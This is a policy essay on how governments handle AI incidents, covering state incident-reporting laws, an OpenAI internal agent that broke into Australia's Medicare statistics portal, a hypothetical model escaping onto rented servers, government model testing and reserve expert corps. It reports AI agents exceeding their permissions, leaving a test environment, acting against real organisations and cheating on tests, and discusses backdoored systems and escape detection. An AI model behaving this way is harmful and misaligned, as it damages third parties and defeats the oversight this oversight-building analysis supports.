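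New York's reporting deadline is less strict than it looks. According to the governor's signing memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, the reporting period begins when a developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, so a company may be able to spend a month establishing the facts before the period begins. California's period begins at discovery, which leaves less room for delay, though a company could still argue about when it discovered that an event met the definition.

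Lowering the threshold would bring in more reports, which someone would have to sort. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how to sort them among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so other states will soon face the same choices.

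The states have not yet published official figures on how many reports they have received. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027. The best available number comes from the complaint in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by November 2026 but had told investigators of more than 80. A court has yet to test these allegations, and the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If the complaint is right, a legal investigation uncovered about three times as many incidents as the company had voluntarily published.

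Incident reports would be of little use against ordinary citizens. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Officials are more likely to abuse a report by hiding it. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency office may pass them to the legislature but doesn't have to. A governor could protect a friendly company by withholding its report until the anonymised annual summary comes out. Sending legislators a copy of each report would prevent this, as it would with routine reports.

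### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

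The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reviewed these messages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
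| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

For up to 54 of those 92 days, nobody had noticed the breach. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The government spent the last nine days passing the news along internally.

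A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days that began on 12 August. A 72-hour limit would have saved 26 of them and a 15-day limit 14, if the law had covered a breach that hurt nobody. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI also has a "Slow Track" for publishing incidents that affect other organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying publication while the victim repairs the flaw is sensible, but it doesn't justify telling the victim late.

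Better monitoring would probably have saved more time than a deadline. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. In August the company itself asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor training and testing for serious incidents (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would be a new legal duty, but it would bind only a few companies and cover only their own experiments.

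The government could have fixed its own part in the delay cheaply. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours. A hotline like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed for the United States in 2024 would have helped, as would any phone line staffed at night. The deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived, but such informal contact was no substitute for an emergency line.

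The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is also considering a new criminal offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

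A criminal penalty could delay reporting further, because a company that reported promptly would be giving evidence to the police. The Australian government expects to give some protection to companies that report on time. American pilots have had similar protection for decades. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and promptly reports it to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Without such protection, Australia might have been better off with the reporting duty and no criminal penalty.

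### A model on rented servers

Nobody in Australia had to stop the agent, because its task had finished months before. An unreleased model that copies itself onto rented servers is a harder case. Suppose the developer is a US company and the model rented the servers under a false name.

If a model escaped, its developer might see a huge file leaving its network, or a cloud provider might see a new customer renting many AI chips with a stolen card. If both missed it, the first to notice could be whoever the model attacked next, and Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July intrusion. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven warning indicators, including deception, manipulation of human operators and covert pursuit of the wrong goals. Only the developer would be able to see most of these, so a government agency would probably be the last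 to learn of the escape.

Detecting that an AI agent has escaped does not stop it. California alleges that on 20 September 2026 OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment, but the run then continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

The developer's next step is to call the cloud provider and the government. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 would require the developer to report the escape only if the model had deceived the developer and materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and would then allow 15 days. Somani and colleagues therefore recommend that developers write escalation protocols in advance and rehearse them. A simple protocol might require a call within an hour of staff confirming that a copy of the weights is outside the company's control.

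The US government would handle a reported AI incident through a system built for human hackers. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyberattack, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victims, and the intelligence director's office combines what the spy agencies know. This division of work would suit an escaped AI model reasonably well. However, the directive gives no role to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which was created later and whose staff would be best placed to judge what the model might do next. Officials could settle CAISI's role quickly, and should do so before an incident happens.

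Most of what follows can happen by agreement:

| Who | What they can do by consent | When officials need a legal order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Shut down its own copies, cancel passwords, give cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the stolen files | It denies the problem and keeps the model running |
| Cloud provider | Suspend the account under its terms of service, preserve the server for investigators, search for other copies | It refuses, or officials want a customer's private data and no life is in danger |
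| Owners of hacked computers | Disconnect and clean their machines | They can't be found or don't reply |
| Foreign cloud provider | The same as a domestic one | It refuses, and its own government has to issue the order |

The companies have good reasons to cooperate. The developer wants its most valuable property back, and cloud providers don't want a customer that pays with stolen cards and may attack their other customers.

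Existing law offers a remedy for several of the remaining gaps. US law lets a provider voluntarily hand over a customer's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and investigators can otherwise ask a judge for a warrant. Courts have also authorised action on the computers of people who did nothing wrong. In 2021 a court let the FBI delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of American machines running Microsoft's Exchange email software without first asking the owners. A judge might approve a similar warrant to delete copies of an AI model, although removing so much software from strangers' computers would be more likely to cause damage.

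Copies abroad are harder to shut down because an American warrant has no force in another country. Chatham House recommends that international bodies keep ready-made tools for particular kinds of crisis, because improvising everything would probably take too long. One example would be a draft agreement between two governments to cut off a named server on request. It would need limits, or a government might use it against a dissident's website.

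If the developer insists nothing is wrong, officials could publish a warning or sue, but to stop the model quickly they would need the power to order a halt. That power carries far more authoritarian risk than anything else in the response. California may be moving in this direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards, and the proposals include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

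### Practice beforehand and investigation afterwards

Exercises can reveal small flaws in a response plan that nobody notices on paper. In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours talking through an imagined attack. After another exercise that September, CISA published a voluntary guide to sharing information about such incidents.

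RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are useful practice for the hardest decisions, but the problem in Australia began at a much lower level. Someone at Services Australia could have found it by emailing a fake warning at night and timing the reply. Exercises should also cover the end of an emergency, so that officials practise returning servers to their owners and powers to the courts.

After an incident, someone has to establish what happened, and the company and the government may both prefer an account that makes them look good. For cyber incidents, the United States had the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and brought together officials and private experts. The board could not compel testimony, but Microsoft cooperated with its inquiry into a Chinese theft of US officials' emails. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the theft and that the company's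 security culture was inadequate.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The board had weaknesses, such as private-sector members whose employers might have an interest in its findings. But President Biden had created it by executive order alone, so the next administration could end its work without asking Congress.

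A board for AI incidents would need a firmer basis. Congress could create it by statute and give its members fixed terms, as it has with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The safety board can demand evidence but can't fine anyone, and courts can't use its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so people risk less by being frank. An AI board might need the same power to demand evidence. California has accused OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, according to WGCU's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), whereas Microsoft chose to help.

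The board should investigate officials as well as companies. In Australia, the emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to, which is embarrassing but not sinister. If officials had used the breach as a pretext to punish a critic, similar documents would have been the best evidence, and a government reviewing itself in private would have had a strong reason not to release them.

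### A warning that came before the harm

The National Security Agency's warning about encryption in December 2026 is an example of a government acting before an incident. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). On 2 December the government called for a faster move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. The companies published a joint statement three days later.

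Officials gave advice, and companies began to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic brought the switch of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. Other large technology companies said they supported the effort. SB 53 played no obvious part, since nobody had been harmed and no model had escaped.

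Reporting went better here than in the Medicare case, partly because the companies had a strong interest in speaking up. They rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and the discoveries made their models look impressive, whereas a hacked health portal made OpenAI look careless. Voluntary warning probably works best for dangers that don't embarrass whoever finds them. Voluntary warnings are also hard to check. The companies say they reported "promptly", but they are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret.

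Keeping the methods secret is sensible because attackers could use them, but officials could abuse that secrecy. The National Security Agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and an agency that learned of a weakness first could quietly exploit it for a while. In this case, two rival companies and the government all knew, which made it harder to keep the weakness secret for long.

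### How much can happen without new powers?

A government can carry out most of a response without new coercive powers. It can staff a phone line, agree on who leads, run exercises, warn likely targets and ask companies to disconnect a server. Existing warrant powers cover much of the rest. The new requirements most worth adding would make a handful of developers monitor their own systems and quickly report serious incidents, including those that hurt nobody. These requirements are coercive, but they give officials little they could use against a citizen.

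Relying on companies' consent has limits, though, and it may not have been enough in the encryption case. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Their joint statement suggests that they continued, arguing that a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A request wasn't enough if the agency was right about the danger, but a power to compel the companies would have halted work that helps defenders if the companies were right. Because the methods are secret, hardly anyone outside the agency and the two companies can tell who was right.

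## What does government testing of AI models add, and can it stay independent?

If a government disagrees with a company about how dangerous a model is, it needs people who have examined the model themselves. In 2023, Britain and the United States both announced bodies to test models. Britain's UK AISI has grown and publishes often, while the American body, CAISI, lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its test results.

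### From access agreement to finding

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to let the government examine new models before release. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) describes how this worked at the US centre, where Reich spent most of 2024 on loan from Stanford University. Each company signed a detailed agreement on how testers would access its model and when they could share their findings. The tests covered a few national security risks, mainly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves.

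The arrangement was voluntary, but Reich thinks the companies gained from it. They could say that an outsider had checked their models, and the test might help them in court if a model later caused a disaster. Reich worried that people would therefore take a government test as a certificate of safety, when the centre had looked at only a handful of dangers.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, on a subject the government chose. The questions cover procedures that could produce something useful or something dangerous. Scale keeps the data private because models learn the answers to widely shared tests. It tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two-thirds correctly. The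 models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, a weakness developers can fix once they know about it.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who got round them. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears to be, and in July it reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A score alone can be too low or too high, so testers also have to read the record of what the model did. They then tell the developer and other officials what they found, and someone in government decides how much to tell the public.

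Developers run similar tests, and the government could read their reports for almost nothing. But a developer that looks hard for dangers makes its own product look worse, as CNAS pointed out, and it can choose which results to stress. It also can't test a rival's unreleased models. In July 2026, UK AISI and the American centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading US models. An American company announcing the same result would have been promoting its own products.

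### A finding that helped Britain prepare

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network had stronger defences and that its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. They spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

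Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that an unrelated fault didn't interrupt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack. The models had no safeguards and faced automated defences but no human defenders. A setup error let them start with more access than the designers intended. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services. However, UK AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed.

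The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks, had helped to review the design, and it responded to the results on the same day. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, though he said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He told organisations to fix software flaws within hours, rehearse their response to an attack, and treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

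UK AISI estimates that models with public weights lag the best closed models by four to six months. Haigh therefore expects open models with comparable hacking ability, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, during 2027. This forecast was his most useful point for planners, because a hospital that reads it in December 2026 has some months to replace its oldest systems.

OpenAI had already written that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. The British government added its own test and an agency that could turn the result into advice for every organisation in the country. It didn't have to compel anyone. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh admitted none of the advice was new. An organisation that ignored it before may well do so again.

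### How the two bodies compare

UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation inside the British science and technology ministry, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the budget of its US counterpart, CAISI, at about one-eighth of that, although most of the companies concerned are based in the United States.

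| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year, and a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A very small team with no permanent director |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry | Part of the Commerce Department; Congress has given it money but has not established it by law |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, which have given way to US government requests | Voluntary agreements; can see American models before allies do |
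| Output | Frequent public reports; more than 30 frontier systems studied in its first two years | Had stopped publishing its safety reports by August 2026 |

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the £120 million, which is enough for almost two more years at the current budget. Reich recalls that the American centre had to start with whatever money the Commerce Department had left over, and he joked that his main qualification was that he cost the government nothing.

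UK AISI isn't especially independent formally. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute advertises its backing from the prime minister's office. But its findings are easier to trust because it publishes many of them, including some that embarrass it. During a hacking test in 2026, AI agents it was running took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute published an incident report, then an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way, and an update on how it was making its tests more secure.

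### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns became director of the centre, then called CAISI, and lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. There can be good reasons to keep a company's former employee from judging its models, particularly if he still owns its shares. But a ban on everyone who has worked for a frontier developer would exclude much of UK AISI's leadership, several of whom came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The administration was also in an open dispute with Anthropic, which makes it harder to believe that a conflict of interest was its only concern.

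Chris Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration, became director a week after that report and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, quotes an official's explanation that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, which may be true. The director of the centre's parent agency then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

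By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In November the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The news agency's sources were two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff.

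Critics worry that the White House could alter findings or tone them down to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a matter of national security so that it can decide in secret. Trump has put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

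Others think the move could give a neglected office more prominence and perhaps more money. A warning about a dangerous model does little good if it never leaves the Commerce Department. Wasil and colleagues worried about this problem in 2024, and a direct channel to the White House would partly solve it.

Both readings could be correct, because testers who report to the president's staff can warn them but can also take instructions from them. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The end of publication is more troubling than the new reporting line, because outsiders can no longer compare what the testers found with what the president says they found. The need to keep attack methods secret doesn't justify publishing nothing. UK AISI published alarming results about American models in December, and the public could judge their importance from the success rates and the caveats.

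The informality is a problem too, because an informal request leaves much less of a record. If a law or written order required the centre to report to the White House, Congress could ask for the correspondence and would know whom to question.

### Could someone abuse the testing itself?

The events of 2026 mostly support Winter and Bullock's view that testing is a fairly harmless capacity, since even a tester under political pressure has no power to ban a model or arrest anyone. But a president who controlled the tester could bury a bad result about a friendly company and publicise one about a critic. If people treated a government test as a certificate of safety, as Reich feared, this favouritism could be worth billions of dollars.

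The models could also be useful to an abusive government. In December, British testers tried a model with its safeguards against hacking switched off, and it took control of a protected network for less than the price of a cheap phone. A security service that borrowed such a model could try it on an opposition party's computers. Intelligence agencies can already do this with the hackers they employ, but using a model would reduce the number of people who had to agree to the break-in. An access agreement could lower the risk by permitting only tests and letting the developer log how officials used the model.

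### A law, a duty to publish and a second reader

Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by establishing it in law. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, roughly a quarter of UK AISI's present budget. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

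The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. It had evidently not taken effect by November, when the centre had a budget of $10 million a year and a different name from the one in the bill. If it hasn't become law when a new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill passed its committee with no votes against, but Obernolte has also included the idea in a larger draft that would override many state AI laws, which gives people who want to keep those laws a reason to oppose it.

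A statute would have prevented only some of what went wrong in 2026. Even if Congress had established the centre, a president could still dismiss its director or leave the post empty. Congress could give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct, but the courts may not uphold that. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the federal consumer finance agency. Courts are more likely to uphold rules about the centre's findings than rules protecting its director.

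A good rule would require the centre to publish a summary of each test within a few months, along with a list of every model it had examined. Without the list, people wouldn't know to ask about a missing report. The centre could leave out anything that would help an attacker, but it would have to say so and give the full version to committees of Congress. The scientists who ran the test should sign the summary and be free to add a dissent, so that a political appointee who wanted to change the conclusion would have to persuade them or overrule them in writing.

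Compulsory publication might make companies less willing to hand over their models while access is voluntary. That risk seems tolerable because one benefit companies get from the arrangement is being able to say that somebody else has checked their work, and that claim is more useful to them if the public can see the result. OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the centre more money and support. A company that refused access because it disliked publication would also give the public reason to suspect a problem with its model.

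Committees that receive a full technical report need someone who can understand it. Congress funded its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995. A small successor could employ a few people who had run such tests and could tell legislators whether the centre had chosen easy tests to get reassuring results. They would work for both parties in Congress, so the president couldn't dismiss them. Unlike most measures for AI emergencies, this would add almost nothing to the executive's power.

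British legislators already get some of this from UK AISI. When Anthropic left the institute out of the tests of a new model in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee to explain the situation. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the institute's research to another committee in December. The institute had found that the length of hacking task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February it was doubling in under five months. MPs could question Burnham about a figure the government's scientists had published, but they had no testers of their own to check it.

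### Can allies check each other?

If one government suppresses a finding, an ally that has tested the same model could publish it. The institutions for this already exist. Ten governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common testing methods. UK AISI also signed agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026.

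The weak point of independent government testing is access to the models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI, and said that no organisation outside the United States had it. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. That is reasonable if a new model can break into networks, but it also means that an American president can decide when, and perhaps whether, an ally can check the American tester's work.

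The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The December results on OpenAI's models show how much Britain gains while it has access.

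Allies can check each other most reliably on models with public weights, such as Kimi K3, which they tested jointly, because nobody can withhold those models. For closed American models, the check depends on the goodwill of the US government, which is the government that most needs checking. Britain could try to gain some leverage by making testing a condition of selling a model there. An easier step would be for the companies to promise, in their agreements with UK AISI, to announce publicly whenever they withhold a model at a government's request. The September request became known through the press.

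### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators offer an alternative to government testing. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

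These evaluators can see things a government tester would miss. UK AISI usually gets a model shortly before release and runs its own tests. An internal OpenAI agent carried out the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, so no test of a finished public model would have revealed it. Someone with an employee's access to training runs and internal use might have found it sooner.

Embedded evaluators are also harder for a president to control because they don't work for the government, but they depend on the company. The Associated Press notes that the AI companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their work. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody in the company asks. A redaction clause can be harmless if it covers only trade secrets, but readers can't easily tell what the company removed. The evaluators could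 help by stating how many passages they had to cut and whether any of the cuts affected their conclusions.

In September the leading companies also promised Trump they would work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as intended. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor that promise. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. Zero Energy is a good answer, because although METR could have run a similar test, METR has no responsibility for the country's hospitals and power grids, and a warning from a private organisation probably wouldn't have made many of them act within days.

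Politicians can pressure a government tester, and a company can pressure a private evaluator it hosts, so a country is safer with both. A president could still pressure a company to drop an evaluator whose reports embarrassed them both. The law could require companies to announce when an evaluator leaves and to let the evaluator explain why in public. It could also protect evaluators who report a serious danger to Congress without the company's permission. The federal whistleblower bill already covers contractors, and a small amendment could clarify that it covers evaluators whether or not the company pays them.

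## How can government get technical experts, and get them quickly?

Government testers and private evaluators both need people who understand frontier models, and AI companies employ most of them. In November 2025 the American testing centre had just over 20 staff, while the leading developers had hundreds of researchers working on safety and security. Even a well-funded government couldn't keep enough specialists on its payroll for a catastrophe that may never happen. Governments therefore also need surge capacity, the ability to bring outside experts into government service within days of a crisis.

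### Why hiring takes so long

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found that even the federal government's expedited ways of hiring an outside expert usually take three to six months. The study drew on interviews with officials and outside experts and a review of federal hiring rules. Winter and Bullock's Institute for Law & AI was one of the three organisations behind it.

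Pay is the best-known obstacle. Top researchers at frontier developers can earn millions of dollars a year, and a few earn tens of millions. The government can pay an outside consultant a base rate of up to about $163,000 a year. Someone earning $2 million would lose more than 90% of their income by taking a permanent job at that rate, but only about $70,000 by serving for two weeks. Low pay is therefore a much bigger obstacle to permanent hiring than to a surge.

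Security clearances are a bigger problem in a crisis. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often more than a year. Only citizens can get a clearance, yet non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Applicants who have used marijuana in the past year may fail even if their state allows it, and agencies differ in how far back they look.

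Another obstacle is that AI engineers are often paid partly in shares. Federal criminal law forbids government employees to work substantially on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Engineers could sell their shares first, but few would do that for two weeks of service.

Slow hiring seems to be a bigger problem than a lack of volunteers. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reports that about 11,000 technologists had told one recruiting organisation, the Tech Talent Project, that they were interested in government work. The project's director asks whether agencies could hire such candidates within two months, since many take another job while they wait. Agencies also lose existing staff. In 2025, a research group at the US tax agency lost 63 employees who had worked at least partly on AI.

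### What the experts would do

O'Brien and colleagues describe seven crises they think could plausibly happen within two to five years. Hackers steal and publish a model that is good at designing biological agents. Someone gets past a commercial model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen. A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir. A company's model works out secret details of American spy satellites from public sources. A foreign state triggers a hidden backdoor in an AI system that defends the power grid. A military system raises false alarms about an imminent attack. An intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes from a test and spreads across the internet.

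In the power grid case, operators notice odd fluctuations in the power flow while their AI system reports nothing wrong. The system has also stopped flagging a kind of probe it used to catch. A week earlier, a hostile state invaded an American ally. The system may be helping attackers, but switching it off would leave the operators with older, fragmented defences when an attack may be under way.

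Power engineers can't resolve this alone, because it requires working out what the model learned in training and what triggers the backdoor. The outside experts would examine the model's logs, try to reverse-engineer the backdoor, and write tests to find the same flaw elsewhere. They would also design a way for people to override the system until the operators could replace it.

In two of the seven scenarios, the AI system that fails belongs to the government. The experts would then be investigating the people who called them in, and those people might prefer to blame a foreign enemy. So the experts' independence matters even when no company has anything at stake.

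### The legal routes for short-term service

Federal law already offers several ways to bring in outsiders for a short time:

| Route | Who can serve | Who pays | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The government, the lender or both | Companies can't take part; each loan needs an agreement; the lender can end it at any time |
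| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | The government, or the expert's usual employer if the expert waives government pay | Experts can't do regular employees' work or fill staff shortages |
| Appointment for a "critical hiring need" | Anyone | The government | It lasts 30 days, with one 30-day extension |
| Contract | The contractor's staff | The government, through the contractor | A new contract usually takes months; contractors can't make the government's decisions |

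The critical-need appointment is the only hiring route that might work without advance preparation. O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could perhaps use it within days or a couple of weeks, though the expert would still lack a security clearance. An agency can also bring in company engineers as consultants, but it first has to check that its own employees don't already do the same work. An agency with a few overworked model testers could therefore struggle to bring in more this way.

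An agency can loosen the financial rules by hiring someone as a "special government employee", a status for people who expect to serve no more than 130 days in a year. These employees can keep drawing their normal salary while they serve, but they need a waiver to work on matters that would affect their own shares.

Contracts can be quicker if they already exist. Some let an agency redirect the contractor's staff in an emergency. Orders under an existing contract take weeks, or at most a month or two. This is why the federal disaster agency signs contracts for supplies in advance.

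The government can shorten nearly all these delays by doing the paperwork beforehand. It can hire an expert and grant them a security clearance, after which the expert goes back to their normal job until an official calls them in.

### A reserve corps

O'Brien and colleagues make six proposals. The most ambitious is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts from companies, universities and elsewhere who already have clearances and train together. They think it is the only proposal that might be enough by itself. They also want agencies to list the AI experts they already employ, write crisis clauses into contracts, speed up clearances, and hire recruiters who understand the field. Finally, they want Congress to pass a new hiring law for AI emergencies or let companies lend staff to the government, as universities do.

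The corps needn't be expensive. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost about $1 million. The government would also pay for their training and for the days they served. Reservists' regular jobs would be protected, as military reservists' jobs are.

The weakness of a reserve is that employers will want their experts most when the government does. If an AI model escapes from a company, that company's security engineers will be busy there. The government would therefore need several reservists in each speciality, from different employers, and shouldn't count on all of them turning up.

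Here is roughly what each kind of expert could do after an alarm:

| | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent team | Judge whether the alarm is real; tell officials whom to call | Direct the newcomers and check their work | Oversee repairs and keep the records |
| Reserve corps | A few members join by secure link | Most of the detailed analysis | Work in shifts; test other systems for the same flaw |
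| Loans and contracts agreed beforehand | Advice by telephone | Start work, if the employer still agrees | Specialised research |
| Loans agreed after the alarm | Informal advice without secret information | Lawyers negotiate | The first people arrive, probably without full clearance |

A reserve corps can't replace a permanent team, because someone has to know on the first day of an emergency which minister to contact and which reservist understands backdoors. Former officials told O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion about who is in charge. Their remedy is joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, held alongside the big AI conferences that many reservists attend anyway.

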